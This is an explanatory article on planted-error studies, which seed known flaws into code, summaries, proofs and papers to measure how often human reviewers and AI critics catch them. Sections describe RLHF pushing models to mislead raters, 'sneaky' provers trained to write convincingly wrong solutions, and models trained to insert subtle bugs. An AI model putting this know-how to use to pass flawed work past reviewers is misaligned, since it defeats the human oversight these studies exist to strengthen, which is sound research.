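# Planted-error studies: measuring how often reviewers catch flaws in AI output

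## What is a planted-error study, and why plant errors at all?

A planted-error study measures how well reviewers find mistakes. Researchers deliberately put flaws into pieces of work, such as computer programs, summaries or scientific papers, and record what each flaw is and where it is. They then give the work to reviewers who have not seen that record and count how many of the flaws the reviewers report. The reviewers may be people, AI systems, or people working with AI help. Software engineers have used the method since the 1970s under the names bebugging, error seeding and fault seeding. AI researchers took it up in the 2020s to learn how often people who judge language model output miss its flaws.

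### Training on human ratings

That need comes largely from how developers train these models. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful or accurate. Developers then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes several answers to the same request, and raters, whom the developer pays or recruits, score or rank them. Training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict raters' judgements. They then adjust the first model over many rounds until its answers get higher scores from the reward model. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe OpenAI's use of these steps and explain that the method is appealing because judging an answer is typically faster and easier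 than writing an ideal one.

Correctness enters this loop only through the rater. Suppose a model writes two programs for the same request, a plain one that works and one that looks more complete but has a bug the rater misses. The rater prefers the second, the reward model learns to predict that preference, and training pushes the model towards programs like it. More generally, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) argues that the reward model learns what people approve of, and a model can exploit any difference between that and what is good. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as some errors escape notice more often than others. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes the likely result as outputs that look good to people but contain errors they consistently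 miss.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that ordinary RLHF training made models better at convincing people their answers were correct, but no better at the tasks. Reviewers had between three and ten minutes to judge each answer. The rate at which they approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. The researchers call these approvals false positives, but in error detection they are misses, because the reviewer let a flaw through. The models are now old and the reviewers were in a hurry, so the direction of the change matters more than the exact figures.

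### The missing denominator

Wen and colleagues could measure this because their tasks came with known right answers, but most of the work people now want from AI systems doesn't. Finding four errors in a long report is a good performance if the report has five and a poor one if it has twenty, and the rater's list doesn't show how many there are. Casper and colleagues cite a finding that raters missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries even with unlimited time. Calculating such a fraction requires a count of the critical errors from a source other than the raters being tested.

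Researchers can ask an expert to read the same work and treat the expert's list of errors as complete, or they can pool the findings of many reviewers and treat the pool as complete. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, rejected both methods for evaluating AI systems that review scientific papers, because human peer review varies too much in quality to serve as a standard, and pooling cannot reveal an error that every reviewer misses.

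When researchers plant errors, they know how many there are to find. If they plant 100 and reviewers find 40, the catch rate (the share of planted errors found) is 40%. They don't need to know how many other errors the work contains. Litvak planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers, 10 in each, and had a range of AI systems check the papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30.

In the same study, all the systems together caught 93 of the 100 planted errors. If Litvak had pooled the systems' catches and used those 93 as his total, the best system would have scored 76% instead of 71%, a small distortion. But the seven errors that no system found were all passages that Litvak had deleted from a paper, where a careful reader ought to notice that something is missing. Pooling would have excluded these hardest omissions, and with them the evidence of a weakness that all the systems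 shared.

A catch rate measures how many of the planted errors a reviewer finds, but not how many false alarms it raises by reporting errors where there are none. Litvak's best system wrote 512 review comments on the 10 papers, and he did not check how many of the comments outside the planted set were correct. The rate also depends on which errors the researcher chose. Litvak's first batch was so easy that the models caught nearly everything, and he had to make harder ones. A 71% catch rate therefore applies only to the errors used in that test, and the same reviewer could have scored very differently on another set.

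### The parts of a study

An early experiment in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) contains most of the parts that later studies reuse. It used short summaries that each answered a question about one aspect of a longer text, such as the setting of a story. The text and its summary are the original work. For each question, one person wrote an honest summary and then a second one with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to detect, which is the planted error. The same person also wrote the criticism that a perfect reader would make of the misleading summary. This criticism is the reference description, which records what is wrong and where.

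The reviewers were other people from the same workforce who had not seen the text before. The researchers asked them to list every flaw they could find, with no time limit. Some worked unassisted, while the assisted reviewers were given eight comments on the summary from a critic, an AI model that reads a piece of work and describes its flaws. Each group saw three kinds of summary (honest, misleading and model-written), which made six conditions, and each question had a different reviewer in each condition. The difference in catch rate between the assisted and unassisted groups estimates how much the critic helps reviewers find flaws.

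A study still needs a rule for deciding whether a reviewer's remark counts as a catch. Saunders and colleagues asked the writer of each misleading summary to check whether the reviewers' comments covered the intended flaw. McAleese and colleagues had raters score each critique from 1 (definitely missed the bug) to 7 (definitely included it). Both methods compare the reviewer's comments with a description of the known flaw. Without that description, a reviewer who rejected a flawed summary for a bad reason would appear to have succeeded. For the same reason, *FindTheFlaws* (2025) collects flawed solutions to hard problems in which experts have confirmed both that an error exists and what it is.

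The last part is the clean control, which is the same or similar work without a planted error. It guards against reviewers doing well by objecting to everything, since a reviewer who calls every program defective has a catch rate of 100% but is useless. The honest summaries in the 2022 study were only loose controls, because honest writers also make mistakes, and reviewers did find genuine flaws in the summaries.

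*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) used a stricter design. Participants used a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs on request, to produce six short Python functions, and the researchers controlled what the agent delivered. In one condition, the clean control, the code was correct. In the second, it was wrong but passed the tests that participants could see, so they could find the defect only by reading the code closely, thinking through the requirements or writing more tests. In the third, the code was wrong and visibly failed the tests, so a participant who accepted it was probably not checking at all. The researchers also varied the order of the conditions between participants so that practice and fatigue would not affect one condition more than the others.

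### Radar screens and secret bugs

People planted false targets before anyone planted errors in programs. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, and the longer they watched, the more submarine blips they missed. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in the laboratory with a simulated display. The National Research Council chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that his subjects' accuracy dropped by about 10 percent in the first half hour and kept falling, more slowly, for the rest of a two-hour session.

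One way to keep operators alert was to put artificial signals on the screen, so that they had something to find during hours when nothing real appeared. SAGE, the American air-defence network of the Cold War, did this. The technique also made it possible to measure how well operators detected aircraft, because the system had a record of each false one it generated.

The original reasoning for adding false signals has not held up especially well. *The Watching* (Gawron, 2019) lists them among the remedies for fading attention, but also reports later work which concluded that watching a screen is exhausting rather than under-stimulating. The practice itself has better support. In *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection* (Mackie, Wylie and Smith, 1994), sonar operators received injected signals and feedback on their performance. Their detection times fell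 markedly, though false alarms rose modestly.

Gerald Weinberg, an American computer scientist, applied the idea to software in about 1970, in his book *The Psychology of Computer Programming*. The scheme was at first a way to train and assess programmers, aimed at those who were overconfident. A system would introduce random errors into the program under test, record what and where they were, and hide that record from the tester. Weinberg thought this would improve motivation, because programmers would know that their program contained errors and that somebody else had put them there. The share of planted errors they found would also indicate how well they were removing the errors nobody knew about.

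By 1981 the emphasis had moved. In a humorous list that he later reposted as *The Art of Bugging* (2015), Weinberg defined "be-bugging" as a means of measuring how well debugging works, from which one can estimate how many unintentional bugs remain. (He added the hope that somebody would remember to take the planted ones out again.)

Weinberg also conceded the main difficulty from the start, which is that nobody can simulate a bug as well as they can simulate an aircraft on a radar screen. An artificial blip can look the same as a real one in every respect that matters to the operator. But a real bug comes from a misreading of the task, a slip of attention or a gap in somebody's knowledge, and a person who deliberately writes a bug has none of these to draw on.

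### Why OpenAI planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues trained critics to find faults in code that ChatGPT had written. For most of their training data, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had caught it in code review. ChatGPT's answers already contained plenty of natural errors, meaning flaws that an author, human or model, makes without being asked to. The researchers could therefore have had critics comment on the unedited answers and asked raters which comments were better. They give four reasons for inserting bugs instead.

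- Style sways preferences. Raters who compare two critiques respond partly to how they are written, so a preference score can overstate how good a critic is at finding faults.
- Obscure claims are hard to check. A critique may allege a problem in some little-known library, and the rater may be unable to tell a real fault from an invented one.
- Raters overlook what a critique omits. To penalise a critic for missing a serious bug, the rater has to find the bug first, which is the very task that raters are bad at.
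- Many answers have no serious flaw. A comparison of two critiques of sound code teaches a critic little about catching serious bugs.

Planting a bug lets researchers ask raters whether a critique mentioned that bug, instead of the vaguer question of which critique is better. Raters agreed with each other more on that question than on whether a critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks, which are true remarks about things too minor to matter. They also agreed more about overall quality when they had a description of a planted bug. These results are good evidence for the first three reasons, though planting only partly addresses the second. A critique usually makes several claims, and the description settles only the one about the planted bug, so raters must still judge the others unaided.

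The fourth reason comes with a drawback. If most of the answers contain a serious bug, reviewers and critics no longer see the mix of sound and flawed work they would see in practice. The bugs themselves also differ. McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs into code typical of what a model writes, and they acknowledge that these bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch than the natural ones raters had already found in ChatGPT's code.

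All of this research raises two questions. The first is whether help from a critic raises the catch rate. It did in the 2022 experiment, from 27% to 45%, but that was one task with one early model, and a critic can also mislead the people it is meant to help. The second is whether planted errors represent natural ones. Litvak calls not knowing this the most important limitation of his study. A critic could be excellent at finding the bugs that contractors think of but poor at finding those that models produce, and a catch rate on planted errors alone would not reveal the difference.

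## How are errors made and planted?

Researchers make planted errors in four main ways. People can write a flawed piece of work from scratch, or edit a flaw into something a model wrote. Software can add errors to correct work, either by applying a fixed rule or by prompting a language model. Researchers can also train a model to write wrong answers that look right. The choice affects what a study costs, how closely its errors resemble natural ones, and how precisely the researchers know what is wrong and where.

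### Writing flawed work from scratch

Saunders and colleagues asked contractors to write misleading summaries that were clearly wrong but would take readers a long time to recognize as wrong. The flaw could be one of accuracy, contradicting something that was hard to find in the text or only implied, or one of coverage, leaving out an important detail that was easy to overlook. The researchers also asked for severe flaws of different kinds.

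One question is about what happened to a girl named Yafa in the winter of 1990. In the honest summary, Israeli soldiers came to take her father. The misleading summary changes "father" to "mother". The writer points out the swap in a criticism and rates it as critical. Nothing in the misleading summary looks odd, so a reviewer can catch the error only by finding the right passage in a long text.

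A less successful misleading summary was written for a question about the disappearance of a man named Mike, whose co-worker eventually finds him dead. In one short sentence, the writer claims that Mike has gone into the woods to urinate. The narrator considers this at one point, so the claim has some basis in the text, but anyone who reads further will learn that it is false. Both reviewers who saw this summary caught the error.

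### Editing what a model wrote

McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs into ChatGPT's code and explain each one as if reviewing another programmer's code. The contractors also tried each bug on an existing critic model to filter out the easy ones. Each contractor then rated four critiques of the program they had altered, three written by models and one made from their own explanation. Contractors usually rated their own explanation higher than an independent rater did, which is a reason not to have the person who plants an error also judge the reviews.

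OpenAI did not release the altered programs, but an example question in the paper shows how small such an edit could be. The task is to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder `/safedir`. A correct version compares whole folder names. A contractor could replace that comparison with a check that the file's path starts with the characters `/safedir`. The new code is shorter, runs, and gives the right result for ordinary paths, but it also opens files in a neighbouring folder called `/safedir_old`. The contractor's note might read, "This compares characters instead of folders, so a path into `/safedir_old` passes the check."

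In the paper, ChatGPT wrote this bug itself, and OpenAI's critic caught it. The bug was therefore a natural error, but the same line of code can be a planted error in another program.

### Rules and prompted models

The method that takes the least effort is mutation, in which software changes one spot in a correct program according to a fixed rule. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of when training teaches a model to bluff, applied such rules to the reference solutions of 974 short Python problems. The rules swap one comparison, arithmetic or logical operator for another, shift a number or index by one, or drop a condition. For example, a function that should accept everyone aged 18 or over might contain the test `age >= 18`. Mutation can change this to `age > 18`, so that the function wrongly rejects only people aged 18.

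The study kept a mutant only if it failed at least one hidden test and the original passed them all, which left 7,358 bugs across 726 problems. The filter is needed because some changes don't affect what a program does. For example, a loop that counts up from 0 in steps of one behaves identically whether it continues while `i < 10` or while `i != 10`. Mutation needs no human labour once the tests exist, and the software can record the exact place of every change. But it produces only local errors, so it can't reproduce the bugs that come from misunderstanding the task.

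A prompted language model can make a wider range of errors, and researchers often give it a taxonomy, a list of error types with definitions, so that it doesn't keep making the same one. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for translations of mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A translation can be valid Lean and still mean something different from the original. One example is the statement that subtracting 5 from a whole number and then adding 5 gives the number back. If the translation declares the number to be a natural number, the formula still looks right but the statement is false. Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0, because natural numbers cannot be negative, so the result for 3 is 5.

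That kind of error belongs to one of 28 categories in the taxonomy. Wang and colleagues produced their flawed translations in four steps:

1. They collected 17,825 pairs of a statement and a sound translation.
2. They had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, work out which categories could apply to each pair and write a flawed version for each, noting the category and location of the error. This gave about 70,000 candidates.
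3. They discarded every candidate that Lean could not compile, since the compiler would catch those errors anyway. That left 56,673.
4. They had the same model classify each error again by comparing the flawed version with the original, and accepted the 52,521 that passed this check.

The same model wrote the errors and checked the labels, so the check could miss categories that the model consistently misapplied. Better evidence comes from a manual check of 200 samples, in which 98% of the labels were correct. But that check averaged only about seven samples per category, so it cannot rule out labeling problems in a few categories.

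In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) combined human and model-made bugs. They started with 3,043 faulty programs people had written for programming competitions and 1,361 repaired versions. They prompted GPT-5 and a smaller, open OpenAI model to add exactly one bug to each program, leaving any human bug in place. The resulting 11,851 programs contain human bugs, model-made bugs or both. The model-made bugs are planted errors, since the models wrote them on request. Granger and colleagues would have preferred bugs that models make unprompted, but considered it infeasible to collect enough, partly because too little information exists about which code came from a model.

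In a small trial, a model repaired fewer of the mixed programs than of the others, and none of the mixed programs in C++. The researchers take this as a sign that human and model bugs interact. A simpler explanation is that each mixed program has an extra bug to fix. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison group with two human bugs. The automatic checks were also weaker than those in *Honesty Is a Race*, because they confirmed that the altered code had valid syntax but not that the added bug made it fail.

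### How the flaws in FindTheFlaws arose

Only three of the five datasets in *FindTheFlaws* contain planted errors. For one, a GPT-4 model inserted subtle bugs into correct competition programs, and the researchers kept the bugs that test cases confirmed. For another, a GPT-4 model corrupted expert solutions to problems in mathematics, science and finance, and the researchers reviewed and corrected every result by hand.

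The third set took the most human work. It uses very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A GPT-4 model drafted a solution that argued for a wrong choice, and an expert then tried to make the flaw subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had a calculator and time to search the internet. The 20 experts, 17 of whom had completed a PhD in a relevant field, changed 165 of the 198 drafts and accepted the other 33. In 19 cases the researchers altered the answer choices, most often because the expert could not build a convincing argument for any of the wrong ones.

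The other two datasets use mistakes that models made without being told to. One contains a GPT-4 model's answers to medical questions chosen so that it got 80% of them wrong. The other contains 452 arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Models argued for each of two opposite answers, and experts marked the faulty sentences. These arguments are a borderline case, because a model that has to defend a wrong answer can hardly avoid making errors. According to the published version of *FindTheFlaws*, the flawed examples came either from adversarial selection or from prompting models to introduce flaws, which people then reviewed.

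### Training a model to be convincingly wrong

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used reinforcement learning to make wrong answers more convincing. They worked with grade-school maths problems that had known answers. A model called the prover wrote solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely each one was to be correct. Training went in rounds:

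1. The researchers trained the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions, including those that the prover had written in earlier rounds.
2. They assigned the prover a "helpful" or a "sneaky" role for each problem and had it write a batch of solutions.
3. They rewarded helpful solutions for being correct and convincing, and sneaky solutions for being incorrect and convincing.

In the most effective version, the reward depends on V′, the amount by which the verifier's score for a solution exceeds the average for its batch. In the sneaky role, a wrong solution with a positive V′ earns V′, and a correct one earns −V′. Any solution at or below the average earns −1. The prover therefore gains only from wrong answers that are more convincing than its other attempts. Because the researchers retrain the verifier each round, crude errors stop earning rewards.

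An early solution to a problem about selling lemonade drifts into a discussion of what the word "lemonade" means. Compare this with a later one, about two flatmates who split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution adds up the areas correctly and sets up the right division, but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It then rounds up to 4 gallons, explaining quite sensibly that nobody can buy part of a gallon, and concludes that each person pays $100. The right answer is 3 gallons and $75. Only the quotient is wrong, and everything after it follows. (The progress was uneven: another solution from the same round gives November 11 days.)

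People working under time pressure also judged the sneaky solutions less accurately as the rounds went on, though the researchers call this a pilot study with design flaws.

The method's automatic grader checks only the final answer, so a planted-error study that used it would have no record of where each error is. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 score small portions of each solution. The worst portion of a wrong solution kept scoring very low while the average rose, which suggests that the flaws had become concentrated in one place. A planted-error study would still need someone to write the reference descriptions of the errors.

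### Models that learn to insert bugs

McAleese and colleagues proposed replacing the contractors who insert bugs with trained models, hoping that the results would be closer to what models normally write. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that their sneaky prover could insert the bugs used to train critics. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) still uses the sneaky role, with a prompt that includes the true answer and an instruction to seem helpful while defending a wrong one.

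Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, took the idea into real software projects. They trained one model in two roles, to insert bugs and to repair them. The reward for inserting a bug depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails the validity checks
- −0.8 if every repair attempt succeeds or every one fails
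- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

A bug scores 0.82 if one in ten repair attempts fixes it, but only 0.1 if half of them do. The highest-scoring bugs are therefore hard but not impossible to repair.

When the researchers simply prompted the model to insert bugs, it made superficial one-line changes. They got better results by telling it to remove large pieces of code, or to undo past changes from the project's history, and then to patch the program so that it still ran. They also turned failed repairs into new bugs. These failures are natural errors because the model made them while trying to fix the program, so they partly avoid Weinberg's old objection that a deliberate bug doesn't come from a real mistake.

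The training raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. But it only partly answers OpenAI's proposal. The model in the repair role receives tests that specify what the code should do, so the reward reflects how hard a bug is to fix rather than how hard it is to notice. The reward also does not favour bugs that resemble natural ones.

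### Cost, realism and control

| Method | Cost | Realism | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write flawed work | High: a person writes every item | Low as a stand-in for model output | High: the writer describes the intended flaw |
| People edit model output | High, especially with experts | Mixed: a person's flaw in a model's work | High, but the model's own errors may remain |
| Rules alter sound code | Very low | Low: only small local slips | Very high: exact location, confirmed by tests |
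| Prompted models alter sound work | Low, apart from the checking | Uncertain: a model writes the flaw, but on request | Moderate: someone must check the labels |
| Trained models write wrong answers | High at first, then low per item | Uncertain: the flaws suit one particular checker | Low: researchers know the answer is wrong, but not where |

The realism column is based on how the errors are made, and only a comparison with natural errors can test it. Errors that trained provers get past a verifier may resemble the errors that RLHF favours, which get past a human rater, although a small verifier model is a poor substitute for a person. For long expert work, having a model draft the flaw and an expert revise it looks like the best compromise. This is expensive, but the expert can make the error subtler and say where it is.

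### An invalid step in a short proof

Mathematical proofs show what makes a planted error hard to spot. Here is a correct proof that n³ − n is divisible by 24 for every odd number n.

1. n³ − n = (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), which is a product of three consecutive whole numbers.
2. One of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by 3.
3. Since n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers. One of them is a multiple of 4, so the product is divisible by 8.
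4. Since 3 and 8 have no common factor, the product is divisible by 3 × 8 = 24.

A researcher can plant an error by replacing step 3 with this: "Since n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are both even. The product of two even numbers is always divisible by 8, so the whole product is divisible by 8."

The new step relies on a false rule, since 2 × 6 = 12 is not divisible by 8. But the proof still reads smoothly because the step's conclusion is true. Step 4 needs only divisibility by 8, so it follows as before. The theorem is also true, and a reviewer who tries n = 3, 5 and 7 gets 24, 120 and 336, all multiples of 24. A reviewer can find the error only by checking whether the reason given in step 3 supports its conclusion.

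The reference description would be: "Step 3 claims that the product of any two even numbers is divisible by 8. This is false, since 2 × 6 = 12. The proof needs the fact that the two even numbers are consecutive."

### Checking a planted error

A planted error has to be actually wrong. If the altered step had only left out the remark about a multiple of 4, some reviewers would have called that a gap and others a harmless abbreviation, and the study would have measured how much detail they expect in a proof. The false rule about even numbers is unambiguously an error. For code, a failing test can confirm the error, but checking the final answer to a problem is less reliable. In *FindTheFlaws*, four of the 95 corrupted solutions to the mathematics, science and finance problems reached the right answer despite significant calculation errors, so a grader that checked only answers would have passed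 them.

Reviewers and graders also need to agree on where the error is. *FindTheFlaws* asked its experts for a clear first error, so that other experts would point to the same step. Wei and colleagues automatically checked bugs that span several files by restoring one file at a time and rerunning the tests. If restoring a file made no failing test pass, the change to that file was not contributing to the bug, and they rejected the whole bug.

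The original work may already contain errors. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, one honest summary states that the Prosecutor's Office of Azerbaijan is responsible for protecting ordinary citizens, and a reviewer objected that the source text mentions no such duty. The writer had used the same sentence in the misleading version, presumably without realising that it was wrong. A reviewer who objects to that sentence is right but has not caught the planted error. Wang and colleagues left out two popular collections of Lean statements because they were known to contain faulty translations. *FindTheFlaws* began with 187 expert solutions for its corrupted set and kept 95, partly because some of the originals contained mistakes.

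Finally, nothing about the edit should give the error away. A comment that no longer fits the code below it or a sudden change of style can lead a reviewer to the right line even if they don't understand the problem. Granger and colleagues told their models not to add comments or change the formatting. Wei and colleagues deleted each project's version history, where the model could have looked up the original code.

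McAleese and colleagues tested for such traces by training classifiers to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small models struggled, which suggests the alterations left no obvious giveaway, since even a small model should be able to learn one. Larger models did steadily better, but this is harder to interpret because they may have been recognising the bugs themselves.

Kirchner and colleagues found that, by the end of the first round, a very small classifier could distinguish sneaky solutions from helpful ones almost perfectly. In the last round it did little better than chance, but under a different reward the two kinds of solution remained easy to tell apart throughout training. When they are easy to tell apart, a verifier trained on them can learn to recognise the sneaky style instead of the errors. It would then have a high catch rate on planted errors but no skill at finding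 natural ones, which lack that style.

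## How is the subtlety of a planted error graded?

A catch rate depends on how hard the planted errors are to notice, so researchers need a way to grade that difficulty. They can assign each error a difficulty level when they plant it, test it on a model before the study, or work out its difficulty afterwards from who caught it.

### Severity and subtlety

An error's severity is how much harm it does, and its subtlety is how hard it is to notice. Suppose a sensor writes its readings in octal (base 8), and a program should convert them with `int(reading, 8)`. A researcher changes this to `int(reading)`, which assumes the readings are decimal, so "144" becomes 144 instead of 100. Every reading from 8 upwards is now wrong, and so is everything the program calculates from it. The program doesn't crash, though, because the digits of an octal number also form a valid decimal number, and the results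 look plausible. A reviewer who doesn't know the sensor's format has no reason to question that line.

Suppose a researcher plants a misspelled chart label, "Temperture". Almost every reviewer will see it, but some may not bother to report it because it changes no result. A low catch rate on trivial errors can therefore reflect what reviewers think is worth mentioning rather than what they noticed.

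McAleese and colleagues used raters' judgements of each bug to measure severity. To measure difficulty, they used the share of human-written reviews that raters considered comprehensive, meaning that the review missed no clear and severe problem. This measure is indirect, since a review can catch the planted bug and still not be considered comprehensive because it missed another problem.

### Levels fixed in advance

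The most elaborate scheme of fixed levels comes from Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were of four types, each at three levels. These examples are from the astrophysics papers:

| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Quotes a cited 14.3% as 16.5% | Credits an observational study with simulations | Turns a cited upper limit into a lower limit |
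| Numerics | Changes a constant from 360 to 370 in one place | Turns −1.5 into −5.1 in the abstract | Divides a whole into 40% and 75% |
| Mathematics | Flips the sign of a minor term | Replaces a sum with a product | Adds a mass to quantities that have no units |
| General issues | Writes "affect" for "effect" | Mentions preliminary checks that appear nowhere in the paper | Contradicts the paper's main text in its abstract |

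Each paper had one clean copy and three altered copies, and each altered copy contained one error of each type. In the first copy, the citation error might be subtle, the numerical error clear and the mathematical error blatant. The levels changed from copy to copy so that each of the 12 combinations of type and level appeared once per paper, except in one paper that had too few equations for the mathematical errors. Because nearly every paper contained every level, a difference in catch rate between levels can't be explained by one level appearing in easier papers.

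The researchers drew the order of levels separately for each type, which let them check whether a blatant error distracts reviewers from the others in the same copy. They found no measurable effect, but they couldn't test whether the presence of other errors matters in itself, because every altered copy had four errors.

A language model made each edit from a written definition of the error, and software checked that the altered paper still compiled. Nobody measured how noticeable each edit was, so its level depends entirely on the definition. One "subtle" mathematical edit starts a sum at n = 0 instead of n = 1. Each term is divided by n², so the first term now divides by zero and the formula is undefined. Swapping "affect" for "effect" is also graded "subtle", although it harms nothing. Zubeldia and colleagues call their levels a severity scale, but the level names describe how noticeable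 an error is.

The researchers warn that they calibrated the levels within each error type, so a level may not mean the same difficulty in another type. In the astrophysics papers, for example, AI reviewers caught 54% of the subtle numerical errors but only 24% of the blatant citation errors. The calibration also failed within one type. In both fields, reviewers caught more of the subtle general errors than of the clear ones. The researchers' explanation is that a typo, though less severe, is easier to spot than a contradiction between a paper's methods and its results.

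A simple rule can replace these judgements. *Looks Fine to Me* classed a defect as silent if the code passed the visible checks and as blatant if it failed them. Anyone can verify such a grade, but it has only two values, and silent defects differed enormously from one another.

### Testing bugs on a critic

When the contractors working for McAleese and colleagues tested their bugs on a critic, they had it review each altered program three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both critics and the research team.

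The rule mainly removes bugs that the critic catches reliably. The researchers replaced the critic twice while they were collecting data, so a bug that passed in the first month might have failed a few months later. Contractors tested many of the bugs against ChatGPT and many others against an early version of CriticGPT, the critic that OpenAI was training.

The classifiers that McAleese and colleagues used to look for obvious giveaways estimated the probability that a program was good. A natural extension would be to use a large classifier's estimate as a grade, counting a bug as subtle if the classifier gives the program a very high probability of being good.

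A classifier's score is a poor predictor of which bugs a critic will miss. In the tenth of cases where the researchers' largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. If classifiers and critics had difficulty with the same bugs, the critics should have missed most of these.

### How filtering changes the scores

Keeping only the bugs that a critic sometimes misses lowers its measured catch rate, even though the critic hasn't changed. Suppose contractors plant 100 bugs. The critic catches half of them 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, so its average is 60%. The contractors test each bug on the critic in three independent tries and keep it if the critic misses it at least once. If the critic catches a bug with probability p, it catches the bug all three times with probability p³, so the contractors keep the bug with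 probability 1 − p³.

- For an easy bug this is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, so about 13.55 of the 50 easy bugs survive.
- For a hard bug it is 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973, so about 48.65 of the 50 hard bugs survive.

On new tries, the critic catches an average of (13.55 × 0.9 + 48.65 × 0.3) ÷ 62.2, or about 43%, of the surviving bugs. The whole drop comes from the mix of bugs, because easy bugs fell from half of the set to 22%. If the critic had had a 60% chance of catching each bug, filtering would have removed some bugs but left its average at 60%.

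The critic must be scored on new tries. Even in that uniform case, its catch rate on the surviving bugs would be only 49% in the three filtering tries, because the contractors discarded every bug that it caught all three times. Reusing those tries to score the critic would therefore understate how often it catches bugs.

What happens to a comparison with people depends on whether they find the same bugs hard. Suppose they catch 50% of the full set:

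| Reviewer | Bugs easy for the critic | Bugs hard for the critic | All 100 bugs | Surviving bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critic | 90% | 30% | 60% | 43% |
| People who struggle with the same bugs | 80% | 20% | 50% | 33% |
| People who find both groups equally hard | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If people struggle with the same bugs as the critic, the critic leads by 10 points before and after filtering. If people find both groups of bugs equally hard, they trail the critic by 10 points on the full set but lead by 7 on the bugs that survive filtering, even though neither has changed. Filtering can also exaggerate the critic's lead, but only if people's catch rates differ between the two groups by more than the critic's, which differ by 60 points.

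McAleese and colleagues found that critics caught more inserted bugs than contractors did. Filtering more likely shrank that gap than widened it, so it is a poor reason to doubt the result. Its effect on their comparison of CriticGPT with ChatGPT is harder to judge, because contractors used both ChatGPT and an early CriticGPT as filters, and filtering could have lowered either model's score more. Filtering also makes a critic look less helpful to human reviewers if that same critic served as the filter, since the bugs were chosen because it tends to miss them.

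Exam questions show how large the effect can be in practice. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) started with 11,990 four-option questions from an examination for Ukrainian judges and wanted to remove those that a model could answer from the options alone. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, only the options for each question, eight times in random orders, and dropped every question it got right five or more times.

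Haiku's accuracy was 38% on the full set and 20% on the 8,128 questions that remained, below the 25% expected from guessing. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, answered 52% of the remaining questions correctly without seeing them. It scored 79% on a sample of the rejected questions, so the filter did remove questions that were easier for other models too. However, Haiku's score was a very misleading measure of how hard the remaining questions were for a stronger model.

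*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem with rankings. The researchers filtered four language datasets with each of 18 models in turn. Stronger filters generally made the questions harder for every model, but the models' ranking depended on which one did the filtering. Most models fell several places on questions they had filtered themselves. The researchers advise against using the filtering model to measure the questions' difficulty.

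They also found that people disagreed more about the right answers to the surviving questions. Something similar could happen with planted errors. If a contractor's "bug" is actually harmless, a good critic has nothing to report, so the bug passes the filter every time. Filtering therefore raises the share of harmless "bugs" in the set unless someone has already confirmed that each bug is real.

The simplest safeguard is to set aside a random sample of bugs before filtering and report every reviewer's catch rate on it. Correcting the scores afterwards is harder. A researcher could give more weight to the remaining bugs that were unlikely to survive the filter, but this requires a good estimate of p for each one, and it cannot account for bugs that the critic always catches, because none of them remain.

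### Grading from the reviewers' results

Researchers can also grade each error after the study by the share of reviewers who caught it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, that share ranged from 8% to 75% across the six silent defects. One defect compared times with `<=` instead of `<`, which merged back-to-back classes into a single time slot, and only one of 12 participants caught it. Nine of 12 caught a defect that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Both defects had the same grade before the study because both passed the visible checks.

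The trouble with a raw share is that it mixes the difficulty of the error with the skill of the people who happened to see it. Participants who rated themselves as beginners in Python caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. No participant saw both the time-slot defect and the refund defect, so some of the gap between them could be due to the people. (One catch against nine is too large a difference for that to be the main reason.)

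Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate difficulty and skill together. In a common version, the probability that a reviewer catches an error is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

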